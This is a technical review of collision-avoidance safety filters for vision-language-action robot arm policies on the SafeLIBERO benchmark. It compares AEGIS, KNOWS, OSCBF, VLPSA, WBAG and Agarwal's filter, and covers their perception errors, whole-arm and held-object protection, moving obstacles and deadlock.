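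Hu and colleagues prove that the calculations after perception are sound under three stated assumptions about perception: that the model named the right object, that the cleaning removed only stray points, and that the cameras covered the whole object. The theorem covers only the end effector and one obstacle. It does not cover a second obstacle, the forearm, or an obstacle that moves after AEGIS has fitted the ellipsoid.

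### SafeLIBERO and the results

SafeLIBERO takes four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Each task has two versions. Level I places the added obstacle close to the target object, and Level II places it farther away, in the arm's path. Hu and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each of these 32 scenarios, with small random shifts in the objects' positions. At twenty commands per second, an episode lasts at most 300 commands (15 seconds), or 550 (27.5 seconds) in the Long suite.

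The benchmark records a collision if an obstacle's position changes at all during the episode. This rule counts an obstacle that the robot knocks over with another object, but it misses a touch that moves nothing. Other groups count collisions differently, so small differences between papers' results mean little. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, scan every contact the simulator registers.

With AEGIS, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.69% to 77.85%, and task success rose from 50.88% to 68.13%. The abstract gives the first gain as "59.16%", which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the collision-free share more than quadrupled, and the share of episodes with a collision fell by almost three quarters, from 81.31% to 22.15%. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz,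 2026) instead reports a relative gain, describing a rise from 77.9% to 82.8% as an improvement of 6.3%.

Although the filter only restricts the robot, Hu and colleagues explain that it raises task success because collisions often ruin the task. In the Object suite, a toppled obstacle often falls onto the target or hides it, and the robot cannot recover. At Level I, π0.5 never put the milk in the basket without the filter but succeeded in 74% of episodes with it.

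A robot can still collide often while completing its task. On the Level I task of putting the chocolate pudding in the basket, the success rate rose from 6% to 92%, but only 32% of episodes were free of collisions. At least 60% of episodes must therefore have included both a success and a collision. Hu and colleagues do not report a safe-success rate.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a later run of AEGIS with π0.5, in which collision avoidance was 64.69%, success 62.81% and safe-success 47.19%. In the Long suite, avoidance was 55%, against the 79.63% that Hu and colleagues measured. The later run looks much smaller, since every suite figure is a multiple of 1.25%, which would fit 80 episodes per suite. The average episode length also differs so much (110 steps against 262) that the two groups must have measured it differently. Still, the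 overall gap in avoidance is 13 points, which is more than I would attribute to chance, and the lower figure is probably the better estimate of what another laboratory would get.

### Collisions while h stays positive

Hu and colleagues plotted h over time for episodes from all four suites, and it never went below zero. Yet about 22% of all episodes had a collision. This can happen because AEGIS computes h from the fitted ellipsoid, so a positive h means that the gripper is clear of the ellipsoid but not necessarily of the real object.

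*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in an earlier experiment on a much simpler machine, a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway drove at 1 metre per second toward a line, 2 metres from the start, that it was not supposed to cross. With an ordinary barrier function, the estimated position stayed behind the line throughout, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds.

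Hu and colleagues list four causes of collisions with AEGIS. The vision-language model may name the wrong obstacle, GroundingDINO may pick the wrong region, and the cleaning may remove so many points that the ellipsoid no longer encloses the object. Fourth, AEGIS constrains only the end effector, so another part of the arm can hit the obstacle even when perception is accurate. They blame the perception and modelling that come before the control step, but do not say how many collisions each cause accounts for.

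Results from other groups help to separate them. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that imitates AEGIS but takes the obstacle's outline from the simulator, so it cannot misidentify the obstacle. The table compares collision rates for this baseline and AEGIS, which I averaged from the per-task results.

| Suite and level | AEGIS, from cameras (%) | Fixed region, from simulator data (%) |
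|---|---|---|
| Spatial I | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Spatial II | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| Object I | 41.5 | 4.0 |
| Object II | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Goal I | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal II | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Long I | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| Long II | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| Average | 22.2 | 20.8 |

Naming and locating errors do not seem to have caused most of the collisions, because the right-hand column is far lower only for Object I, where the obstacle stands right next to the target. Perception may well be to blame there, although AEGIS's stricter rule would also count an obstacle that the target nudged on its way out. Elsewhere, a filter with the correct object still had collisions in 9% to 36% of episodes. English and colleagues also took obstacle positions from the simulator, for a different filter that corrects whole action chunks, and still had collisions in 17.2% of episodes. Both filters guard only the end effector, as AEGIS does,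 which could account for many of the remaining collisions.

Some collisions may also be hard for any filter to prevent. *DetAug* (2026), which trains obstacle avoidance on altered demonstrations, found several SafeLIBERO tasks infeasible for its method because every recorded way of handling the object would have hit the obstacle.

### Reading the target from the policy

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the object in the robot's way. The model is too slow to run at every step, so AEGIS runs it once, and the keep-out region stays where it was even if the object moves. For this reason, KNOWS, a filter Park and colleagues released in June 2026, instead identifies the object the robot is trying to reach and treats everything else as an obstacle.

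At the start of each episode, KNOWS uses a segmentation model to outline every movable object in the image and fits an ellipsoid to each. At every later step, it outlines the objects again and moves each ellipsoid to the object's new centre without refitting the shape. If the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, KNOWS keeps that object's ellipsoid at its last position. It also compares colours so that two objects do not swap identities.

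KNOWS finds the target using the policy's own attention. An attention head is a unit in the network that assigns weights to parts of the input, including patches of the camera image. Park and colleagues ran π0.5 through four episodes and measured how much weight each head put on the object the robot was approaching, or on the destination when the robot was placing something. A few heads weighted these strongly, and the best was head 3 of layer 12, which they used alone in all their main experiments.

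At each step, KNOWS adds up the weight that falls on each object over a short window of recent frames, then divides by the object's area in the image so that large objects have no advantage. It treats the object with the highest score as the target and removes that object's keep-out region. If the target's lead over the runner-up is too small, KNOWS keeps the regions around all objects.

Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the policy has already done most of the computation. Outlining the objects takes 19.3 milliseconds, finding their depth and centres 9.1, identifying the target 9.4 and solving the QP 11.4. The whole filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available at twenty commands per second. That figure is an average, so some control cycles presumably overrun. It also excludes the policy, which takes 243 milliseconds per chunk and ran on a second high-end graphics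 card.

Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode and then stops. The table averages their results over the suites. "Fixed region" is the baseline that takes the obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates it.

| | Unfiltered (%) | Fixed region (%) | KNOWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles, collisions | 82.3 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
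| Static obstacles, safe-success | 15.8 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Moving obstacles, collisions | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 |
| Moving obstacles, safe-success | 21.4 | 25.5 | 55.8 |

The fixed region is nearly useless once the obstacle moves. KNOWS does about as well with moving obstacles as with static ones, which accounts for the 43% gain reported in the abstract (again in percentage points). The comparison is better evidence for updating the region than for using attention, because the baseline does neither. Agarwal updates the region with less computation by following the hazard with optical flow, which tracks image points from frame to frame.

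KNOWS performs poorly on the long tasks, where the robot handles two objects in turn. With static obstacles in the Long suite, it completed 49% of episodes at Level I and 35% at Level II, compared with 58.5% and 47% with no filter. At Level II, it had collisions in 39.5% of episodes and a safe-success rate of 24%, compared with 14% and 42.5% for the fixed region.

One plausible cause is that the attention signal is weakest when the policy is performing poorly. Park and colleagues recorded attention, without using it for control, in 80 Long episodes, of which 44 succeeded and 36 failed. A randomly chosen success had a higher score for early attention on the target than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. So in episodes that are going badly, KNOWS is more likely to pick the wrong target or none, and either mistake leaves a keep-out region around an object the robot needs to grasp.

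### A margin for bounded error

Even when the system identifies the right object, the keep-out region will be slightly misplaced. The simplest remedy is to enlarge it. A more careful one is the measurement-robust control barrier function, which *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) develops for robots that estimate their state from camera images.

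The filter has an estimate x̂ instead of the true state x, along with a bound ε on the distance between them. The ordinary condition might hold at x̂ and fail at x, so Dean and colleagues subtract the most that the error could matter:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε·(k_f + k_α + k_g·‖u‖) ≥ −α·h(x̂)

The constants k_f, k_α and k_g bound how fast L_f h, α·h and L_g h can change as the state changes. Dean and colleagues prove that any suitably smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the true state in the safe set. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

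The margin grows with the size of the command, ‖u‖, because uncertainty about the obstacle's position also makes the direction away from it uncertain, and a wrong direction matters more at high speed. This dependence on ‖u‖ makes the constraint curved, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a QP. The problem is still convex, and Cosner and colleagues solved theirs 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

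In the earlier example, the gripper had 3 cm of clearance, a combined radius R of 7 cm and α = 5, and the filter changed the command from (0.25, 0.10) to (0.15, 0.10) m/s. The relevant state is the gripper's position relative to the obstacle, so k_f = 0, k_α = α = 5 and k_g = 1/R, or about 14 per metre. If the cameras may misplace the obstacle by 5 mm, adding 5 mm to its radius would reduce the forward speed to 0.125 m/s. The robust condition gives about (0.114, 0.094) m/s, which is a little slower because it also allows for error in the obstacle's direction. With an error of 2 cm, the command falls to about (0.03, 0.05) m/s, and the gripper barely moves.

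Dean and colleagues also calculate how large the error can get before no command satisfies the condition. In this example the limit is 7 cm, but the motors would reach their limits sooner, because at an error of 6 cm the gripper would already have to back away at more than 1 metre per second.

The robust version kept both the estimated and the true position of the Segway behind the line. Cosner and colleagues set ε to 0.4 metres, a fifth of the Segway's 2-metre track, after comparing the camera's estimates with motion capture measurements. On a table crowded with cups, even a margin a tenth as large would put much of the workspace out of reach.

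Finding a valid bound on the perception error is the harder problem. In simulation, Dean and colleagues estimated a Segway's position and tilt with a model trained on 800 images, assuming a maximum error of 0.2. The robust run stayed safe, but its largest error was 0.201, slightly over the bound. They point out that machine learning usually reports average error, while a guarantee needs a bound at every state. In their analysis, that bound depends on how densely the training data cover the region around the state. GroundingDINO provides no such bound. AEGIS and KNOWS have no error term in their barrier conditions, and Agarwal lists adding one as a possible path to stronger guarantees.

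### When the filter guards the wrong object

A margin helps if the keep-out region is a few millimetres out of place, but not if it surrounds the wrong object, perhaps half a metre from the right one. If AEGIS names a harmless object as the obstacle, the real obstacle has no protection, and h stays positive even as the arm knocks that obstacle over. If it names the target, the region surrounds the object the robot has to grasp, and the arm will probably hover nearby until time runs out. AEGIS names the obstacle only once, so either mistake lasts the whole episode.

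KNOWS can make a mistake at any step and correct it at the next. Choosing the wrong target leaves that object unguarded and blocks the robot from the one it needs. When the attention is ambiguous, KNOWS guards everything, which lowers task success but not safety. That seems better than choosing a wrong target. KNOWS also depends on its segmentation model, because an object that the model does not outline gets no keep-out region. Park and colleagues tuned theirs to segment the objects in their scenes.

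I know of no measurement of how often AEGIS names the wrong object. SafeLIBERO makes the task fairly easy, with one added obstacle per scene and a list of likely names in the prompt, and a real kitchen provides neither. Several of the better published results avoid the question altogether. Wilkinson and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with the simulator's own labels to save on model calls, so their 91.2% of episodes without a collision assumes that the filter always has the right name. (They also use Poisson safety functions in place of ellipsoids.)

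*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives an example, outside simulation benchmarks for robot arms, of a vision-language model missing a hazard. In one of five trials of a task, the model named a trash can and a table as obstacles but omitted a wet-floor sign that was plainly visible in its input image, so the system never enforced a constraint for the sign. The hazard was the wet floor rather than the sign itself, but the same kind of omission would leave a glass on a table unprotected.

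## Protecting the whole arm, the held object and a moving scene

AEGIS and KNOWS stop only the robot's hand from entering the keep-out region. Even with a perfect region around the glass, neither would have prevented the accident in Agarwal's example, where the forearm knocks the glass over. A carton in the gripper can also hit things. A region fitted at the start of an episode is little use once somebody has moved the glass.

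### From a point on the arm to the joints

The joint angles q determine where every point of the arm is. For a given point, such as the elbow, the Jacobian J(q) is a table with one column per joint. Each column holds the velocity the point would have if that joint turned at one radian per second while the others stood still. Multiplying the table by the joint velocities q̇ gives the velocity of the point. If h measures the clearance there, the chain rule gives

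ḣ = ∇h · J(q) · q̇ + ∂h/∂t

where ∇h points in the direction in which clearance grows fastest, and ∂h/∂t is the change due to the obstacle's own motion. The barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α·h is then a linear inequality in the joint velocities, and the QP can hold one such inequality for every point the designer wants to guard.

Suppose a flat arm has three joints and three 30 cm links, bent into three sides of a square. The elbow is 30 cm above the base, the wrist is 30 cm to the right of the elbow, and the hand is 30 cm below the wrist. Turning the base joint at 1 radian per second moves the elbow left at 0.30 m/s. If an obstacle is 2 cm to the left of the elbow and α = 5, the elbow may approach it at up to 0.10 m/s, so the base joint may turn at no more than 0.33 radians per second.

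Suppose the policy commands the hand to move straight up at 0.30 m/s. The smallest joint velocities that achieve this are 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33 radians per second, but they move the elbow toward the obstacle at 0.20 m/s, twice the limit. Joint velocities of 0.33, 0.67 and −0.67 radians per second move the hand the same way and keep the elbow within its limit. Both move the hand correctly because the arm has three joints and the hand's position takes only two numbers. If the joints turn at 1, −1 and 1 radian per second, the hand stays still while the elbow moves left at 0.30 m/s. A person can do something similar by keeping a palm flat on a table and swinging the elbow outward.

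Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, write the general relationship as

q̇ = J⁺·ν + N·q̇₀, with N = I − J⁺·J

Here J is the hand's Jacobian, ν is the commanded hand velocity, and J⁺ is an inverse of J that turns ν into joint velocities. The matrix N removes the part of any joint motion q̇₀ that would move the hand. A VLA policy that commands the hand supplies ν, and the low-level controller supplies q̇₀, often to hold the arm in a posture from which it can move easily. The motion of the elbow and forearm depends on both ν and q̇₀.

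A filter that can edit only the hand command therefore has fewer options. In the example, if the controller picks the smallest joint velocities, the filter has to change the hand's velocity from (0, 0.30) to (0.06, 0.18) m/s to protect the elbow, even though the arm could have carried out the original command safely with different joint velocities.

Park and colleagues report occasional elbow and upper-arm collisions when using KNOWS for this reason. They name two remedies: a filter can model what the controller will do with the hand command, or it can sit below the controller and edit the joint commands directly.

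### Five ellipsoids and a predicted elbow

Agarwal models the controller and, like AEGIS, places a separating plane between two ellipsoids. His filter protects five ellipsoids instead of one: one around the gripper, one around the wrist, and three overlapping ones along the long forearm link. Each adds one inequality and one rotating plane to the same QP. No ellipsoid covers the elbow, the upper arm, or an object in the gripper.

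For each ellipsoid, the filter multiplies the hand command by J_k·J⁺, where J_k is the Jacobian at the ellipsoid's centre. This assumes, as in the example, that the arm uses the smallest joint velocities that produce the commanded hand motion. The simulated arm's controller adds its own motion in the spare direction, so the product only estimates how the forearm will move. If the square arm's controller added the hand-preserving motion at half speed, the elbow would approach the obstacle at 0.25 m/s, while the filter would predict 0.10 m/s.

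The prediction is accurate enough to reduce collisions. On SafeLIBERO with static obstacles, and with perception and the controller unchanged, Agarwal measured collisions in 31.31% of episodes when the filter guarded only the hand and 25.19% when it guarded all five ellipsoids. With exact obstacle shapes from the simulator, the rates were 21.94% and 14.44%. The remaining collisions also moved the obstacle less, with a median displacement of 32.5 mm with five ellipsoids, compared with 147.7 mm without a filter.

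Safe-success, however, rose only from 51.56% to 52.88%, and task success fell from 65.62% to 61.62%. Neither change was statistically significant. Many episodes that would have ended in a collision ended with an unfinished task instead. The share of episodes that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with five ellipsoids.

### Filtering torques

Morton and Pavone's filter, OSCBF, acts after the hand command has been converted to a joint command. One version edits joint velocities and the other edits torques, using the second-order barrier condition that torque control requires. They enclose a Franka Panda arm in 21 virtual spheres and write one constraint for each pairing of a robot sphere with an obstacle sphere. Other constraints keep the joints within their limits and the arm away from singularities, which are configurations, such as full stretch,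 where the hand loses a direction of motion.

The argument for filtering torques instead of velocities is that a velocity filter relies on a low-level controller to reach the velocities it computes, which motors with limited torque cannot always do during fast motion. In one simulation, a fast straight-line command repeatedly directed the hand into a forbidden region. Both filters kept the hand out, but the velocity filter let it stray from the line and the torque filter did not. The torque filter takes little computing time, running between about 1,900 and 3,100 times a second with 168 constraints on a small desktop computer.

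OSCBF also penalises changes to the hand's motion and changes to the spare joint motion separately, so the designer can decide which to give up first. For the square arm, a large penalty weight on the hand's motion produces the joint velocities 0.33, 0.67 and −0.67, and the hand moves as commanded. With every weight set to 1, which Morton and Pavone report worked well in all their experiments, the hand's velocity becomes roughly (0.06, 0.19) m/s, little better than editing the hand command. Adjusting the joints directly therefore helps only if the weights favour the hand.

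All of this was in simulation, with obstacles of known position and shape. When constraints conflict, OSCBF relaxes them at a high penalty. Morton and Pavone say this enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it.

### One barrier for the whole scene

The filters above need a simple shape for each object. That becomes awkward on a crowded table, where there are many objects and ellipsoids fit some of them badly. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, replace the shapes with one function for everything. They start from an occupancy map, a grid of small cells marked free or occupied, and solve Poisson's equation in the free space:

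∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The designer chooses f, which must be negative everywhere. In two dimensions, h is like the height of a rubber sheet pinned down along the edges of the obstacles and inflated from below. It cannot have a lowest point in open space, because at such a point the sheet would curve upward or stay level in every direction, and the second derivatives could not add up to a negative number. The lowest value is therefore the zero on the obstacles, and h is positive everywhere else. Bahati and colleagues also show that the slope of h is never zero on an obstacle's surface, which the invariance theorem requires.

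Ordinary distance to the nearest obstacle meets these conditions too, but it has kinks. In a gap 20 cm wide between two walls, the distance to the nearest wall, in metres, is x on the left half and 0.2 − x on the right. The nearest wall switches at the midpoint, so the filter's push abruptly reverses direction there. With f = −2, Poisson's equation gives h = x·(0.2 − x), which is smooth all the way across. With α = 5, the distance function limits the approach speed to 5 cm/s at 1 cm from a wall and 25 cm/s at 5 cm, while the Poisson function allows about 5.3 and 37.5 cm/s. The two nearly agree close to the wall, where the limit matters most.

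A smooth function is not enough on its own, because a robot's surface has infinitely many points and a QP can handle only finitely many constraints. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, prove that a finite sample of points is enough. They choose the points so that every spot on the arm is less than ε from one of them, then enlarge every obstacle by ε. If all the sample points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays outside the real ones, because every spot on the arm is closer to some sample point than that point is to any obstacle.

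A smaller spacing ε requires more points, while a larger one enlarges the obstacles more. With ε = 10 cm, 30 points cover a Franka FR3 arm, but every obstacle grows by 10 cm on all sides, which would close off most of a cluttered table. With 5 cm, the arm needs 121 points. At 20 cm and above, the QP sometimes had no solution in the restricted workspace. The theorem also assumes that the points can be kept safe. This assumption can fail when an obstacle approaches the arm's base, which cannot move out of the way, or moves too fast for the joints to avoid it.

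To test the method, Wilkinson and colleagues mounted a ball on a second robot arm and moved it into the FR3's workspace, sometimes by hand. The barrier stayed positive at every sample point. The filter computed the obstacle's position from the second arm's joint readings, so the test relied little on perception.

VLPSA, which Wilkinson and colleagues built for π0.5, applies the method to a table seen through real sensors. The main engineering problem was speed, because a map of a 2.4 m cube with 1 cm cells took 261.6 milliseconds per cycle on a high-end graphics card. VLPSA instead uses two maps, one with 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and one with 1 cm cells for a smaller region around the task, which reduces the cycle to 8.5 milliseconds.

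The fine solution must be zero along the border of its region, even in empty space, so using it alone would create a false wall there. VLPSA removes this wall by taking the larger of the coarse and fine values at each point when it joins the maps. This does not hide real obstacles, because a coarse cell counts as occupied if any fine cell inside it is.

Because VLPSA commands the joints directly, it can swing the elbow aside while the hand continues along the policy's path.

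### The object in the hand

When the robot picks up a carton, the carton effectively becomes part of the robot. A filter that does not account for this won't keep the carton from hitting things. If its map comes from live sensors, it may also treat the carton as an obstacle pressed against the gripper and try to move the hand away from it.

VLPSA adds sample points for the held object. It takes a bounding box from an object detector, enlarges it by the furthest the object could shift in the grip, and attaches it to the hand. It then removes the parts of the box that sensor data shows to be empty and spreads sample points over the rest. The mapping software also uses these points to determine which cells to ignore. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the object stays clear of obstacles if it stays inside the box, the box stays fixed to the hand, and the box starts clear of obstacles.

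The last condition fails at almost every pick-up, because the object is resting on something. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the barrier condition to bring the object back toward the safe set as the hand lifts it. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) have the same problem in *WBAG*, whose filter also covers the whole arm and the held object. They state that their guarantee holds before and after the grasp, but not across the grasp itself. At that moment the set of guarded parts grows, and the newly attached object may already be too close to its neighbour.

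Zhen and colleagues edit the hand command using much the same prediction as Agarwal, and guard against collisions with any object the task does not require the robot to touch. They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO with and without each part of the protection, and counted an episode as safe if none of those objects moved more than 10 mm.

| What the filter guards | Safe episodes (%) | Safe-success (%) |
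|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy alone) | 21.25 | 19.00 |
| Gripper and held object | 68.40 | 46.96 |
| Whole arm, no held object | 77.50 | 46.31 |
| Whole arm and held object | 97.38 | 59.38 |

Each partial filter still had collisions in more than a fifth of episodes, while the complete filter had them in fewer than 3%. Removing the held-object points from VLPSA similarly reduced its share of collision-free episodes from 91.2% to 76.7% and its safe-success rate from 52.1% to 38.0%.

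Zhen and colleagues also tested the AEGIS hand ellipsoid against all the objects in the scene, and it kept 82.75% of episodes safe, more than either partial filter in the table. This is probably because the ellipsoid is large. Its default size is already roomy, and for milk, orange juice and alphabet soup its settings lengthen one half-axis from 11 to 20 cm. A hand-only filter with these settings already protects part of the held object, but its designers have to know the objects in advance.

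The complete WBAG filter takes 26.76 milliseconds per step on average, more than half of a 50-millisecond control period. The search for the closest points between the robot and the obstacles takes up three quarters of the filter's time.

### Following a hazard that moves

Agarwal's filter fits an ellipsoid to the hazard once and then moves it using optical flow. At the start of the episode, it marks a grid of pixels around the hazard's centre in the fixed camera's image and keeps those whose depth matches the hazard's. The standard Lucas–Kanade algorithm tracks these pixels through later images. The filter discards a pixel if tracking it forward and then backward does not return it to its start, or if its depth no longer matches. The median shift of the remaining pixels gives the hazard's new position in the image.

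An image position does not determine a position in space, so the filter assumes that the hazard is still at its original height and places it where the camera's line of sight meets the horizontal plane at that height. The ellipsoid keeps its original shape and orientation. The method therefore works better for a cup sliding across a table than for one that somebody lifts or tips over.

An update takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop processor and runs after every fifth command, so the region can move partway through a chunk. The per-step segmentation in KNOWS handles lifted objects but needs far more computing power.

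To test the complete filter, Agarwal ran 624 episodes under each of six conditions: a stationary hazard, one circling with a radius of 25 mm, one shuttling back and forth over 300 mm, and three that moved away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and stopped. Moving hazards travelled at 50 mm per second. He also ran AEGIS and OSCBF using their original code, with the same policy and episodes. The table gives averages over the six conditions.

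| | Unfiltered (%) | AEGIS (%) | OSCBF (%) | Agarwal's filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (hazard disturbed by more than 1 mm) | 65.62 | 35.74 | 48.96 | 27.27 |
| Collisions (recorded contact with the robot) | 53.85 | 23.61 | 31.86 | 13.17 |
| Task success | 62.93 | 62.55 | 65.17 | 61.38 |
| Safe-success | 29.35 | 44.90 | 41.88 | 50.43 |

Agarwal's filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS. Its safe-success was also higher overall, but not significantly, and AEGIS was slightly ahead when the hazard circled. AEGIS does well for a filter that never updates its region, partly because some hazards barely leave the region fitted at the start.

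The comparison with OSCBF is weaker evidence because the filters enclose different volumes of the robot. OSCBF's published spheres stop short of the open fingertips, while the other two filters' ellipsoids enclose the gripper with a margin. Agarwal did not tune OSCBF's spheres or gains. When he enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of the fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, not significantly different from his own filter's 22.44%. A few centimetres of extra margin therefore account for much of the gap, and the results do not show that torque filtering protects less well.

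Agarwal also measured the effect of never updating the region. In the 300 mm condition, collisions occurred in 45.99% of episodes with no filter, 30.29% with the region frozen at the start, 22.44% with the region updated by optical flow, and 18.43% with exact shapes and motion from the simulator. Safe-success was 45.51% with the frozen region and 56.41% with optical flow. The frozen run gave the object detector a different description of the hazard, so some of the difference between the frozen and optical-flow runs may come from detection. In a second experiment that used the same description throughout, the collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% when the filter updated the region every 1 to 20 commands, then rose to 28.37% at 40 commands and 29.97% at 80, almost the frozen rate.

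Running the detector again during the episode left the collision rate at 30.13%. To avoid jumping to another object, the filter accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the previous one, and in 440 of 624 episodes it accepted none. When the hazard was stationary, refitting made results worse by 8.81 percentage points because the fitted shape changed from one frame to the next.

Position estimates from optical flow were off by 48 to 50 mm, compared with 37.3 mm when the filter knew the true motion. Agarwal tested the effect of such errors by deliberately shifting the region. The filter kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions when the region was 25 mm out of place, and 72.6% when it was 50 mm out of place. It kept only 27.6% when the hazard moved 50 mm away from a frozen region.

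On the physical arm, with a person again carrying the hazard into its path, the filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. If the filter had no effect, a difference in contacts this large would occur by chance about once in ninety such experiments. However, the person's movements varied between episodes, and Agarwal reports no significance test.

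### VLPSA on hardware, and how good its map has to be

VLPSA rebuilds the map and solves Poisson's equation 40 times a second, so a person's arm or a rolling ball appears in the barrier like any other obstacle, without being tracked individually. On the real FR3, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supply the map. A detector finds the banana and the bowl, and the software clears their cells so the robot may touch them.

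Wilkinson and colleagues show the arm picking up the banana from a cluttered table without the collisions that the unfiltered policy caused. In a longer trial, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. They don't report how many attempts they made or how often the system failed, so these trials show only that it can work, whereas Agarwal's 32 episodes give at least a rough success rate.

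The guarantee requires the map to show every obstacle as at least as large as it really is. Wilkinson and colleagues list several ways in which real sensors fall short of this. The arm appears in its own sensor data, so the software discards readings near the arm, and it widens that zone by 2 cm to allow for calibration errors, depth noise and the arm's motion during a scan. An obstacle that starts inside the zone may disappear from the map. Occlusion is also a problem, and they name better prediction of hidden shapes as future work. They do not measure how quickly collisions increase as the map gets worse. Agarwal's shifted regions come closest to such a measurement, but for a different filter.

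Even in simulation, without sensor noise, 8.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes still had collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulated collision shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects. When the arm touches the invisible part of a collision shape, the contact forces disturb its motion, and it may then hit the object itself.

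### Which figures can be compared

As the table shows, these filters can't be ranked by their headline numbers, even though all of them ran on SafeLIBERO with π0.5. AEGIS appears in each study, but only Hu and colleagues ran it with the hand's orientation locked. The other AEGIS figures come from reruns.

| Study | What counts as a collision | AEGIS, collision-free (%) | AEGIS, safe-success (%) | New filter, collision-free (%) | New filter, safe-success (%) |
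|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Added obstacle moves at all | 77.85 | not reported | – | – |
| Agarwal | Added obstacle moves more than 1 mm | 69.25 | 49.75 | 73.00 | 51.69 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues (VLPSA) | Visible shapes overlap, or obstacle moves without recorded contact | 73.0 | 54.4 | 91.2 | 52.1 |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any object outside the task moves more than 10 mm | 70.87 | 51.06 | 97.38 | 59.38 |

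Figures can be compared within a row, because each study ran its filters on the same policy and scenes and counted collisions the same way, but not across rows. Results for AEGIS alone range from 64.69%, in the smaller rerun in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair*, to 77.85%, which is a wider gap than the one between WBAG (97.38%) and VLPSA (91.2%). Even the gains over AEGIS are hard to compare across rows, because Agarwal's filter found the obstacle from camera images and a model's guess at its name, while Wilkinson and Zhen and their colleagues took the objects' identities from the simulator.

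The moving-obstacle results are even harder to compare. Park and colleagues moved the obstacle for 1.5 seconds to block the robot, whereas Agarwal's hazards followed fixed paths at a slow, constant speed. The similarity between the collision rates, 26.9% for KNOWS and 27.27% for Agarwal's filter, is a coincidence.

Across the rows, whole-arm protection has cut collisions much more than it has raised safe-success. Compared with AEGIS in the same study, safe-success changed by +1.9 percentage points for Agarwal's filter, −2.3 for VLPSA and +8.3 for WBAG. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks (55.5% against 68.1%). The shortfall was largest in the Object suite, where VLPSA completed 39.0% of tasks and AEGIS 68.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues found that many of the failures happened because the policy, after being pushed off its path, kept reaching for an object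 that the filter would not let it touch.

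## What the correction does to the policy, and what happens when no safe command exists

A filter changes where the arm goes, but the policy still chooses the next move. That mismatch lay behind many of VLPSA's unfinished tasks.

### Corrected into unfamiliar positions

Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with AEGIS and call it safety-induced distribution shift. To clear an obstacle, the filter may lift the gripper higher or push it further sideways than it went in the training demonstrations. The policy learned what to do from the states in those demonstrations, so in other states its commands can become erratic, and the robot may never get back to the target. In the Long suite, AEGIS avoided collisions in 79.63% of episodes but completed the task in only 43.75%, so at least about 36% of episodes ended without a collision but with the task unfinished.

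Agarwal's filter barely changed the failure rate on static SafeLIBERO episodes (40% without it, 38.4% with five ellipsoids guarding the arm), but with the filter, more than half of the failures were safe, meaning the robot avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task. Safe failures rose from 1.50% to 21.94% of all episodes. Distribution shift can't explain all of that rise, since the unfiltered policy would probably have failed many of the same episodes by hitting something.

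Action chunks add to the problem, because LIBERO commands are displacements. If the filter pushes the gripper 3 cm to the right during the second command, the remaining commands start from the wrong place, and the gripper ends the chunk 3 cm to the right of its intended position. The policy cannot respond to the error until its next call. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrected state and commands back into the policy.

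Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train VLA models on richer data that covers these unfamiliar regions. That might work, but it requires retraining the policy, and avoiding that was part of the appeal of a separate layer.

### Deadlock

Sometimes the filter keeps blocking the policy's command and the robot stalls. In the earlier worked example, the gripper slid around the obstacle because the policy's command had a sideways component. Suppose the policy instead commands (0.25, 0) m/s, straight at the obstacle's centre. The filter reduces the forward speed to five times the clearance and adds no sideways motion, because the smallest correction never includes any. Within a second the gripper has almost stopped, less than a millimetre from the keep-out region. The camera image then hardly changes between calls, so the policy is likely to repeat nearly the same command.

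For a round obstacle this is unlikely to last. If the gripper is slightly off centre and keeps heading for a target behind the obstacle, it slides further off centre and eventually gets past. A flat obstacle is worse because the gripper slides along the face until it is directly opposite the target, and the policy steers it back if something nudges it sideways.

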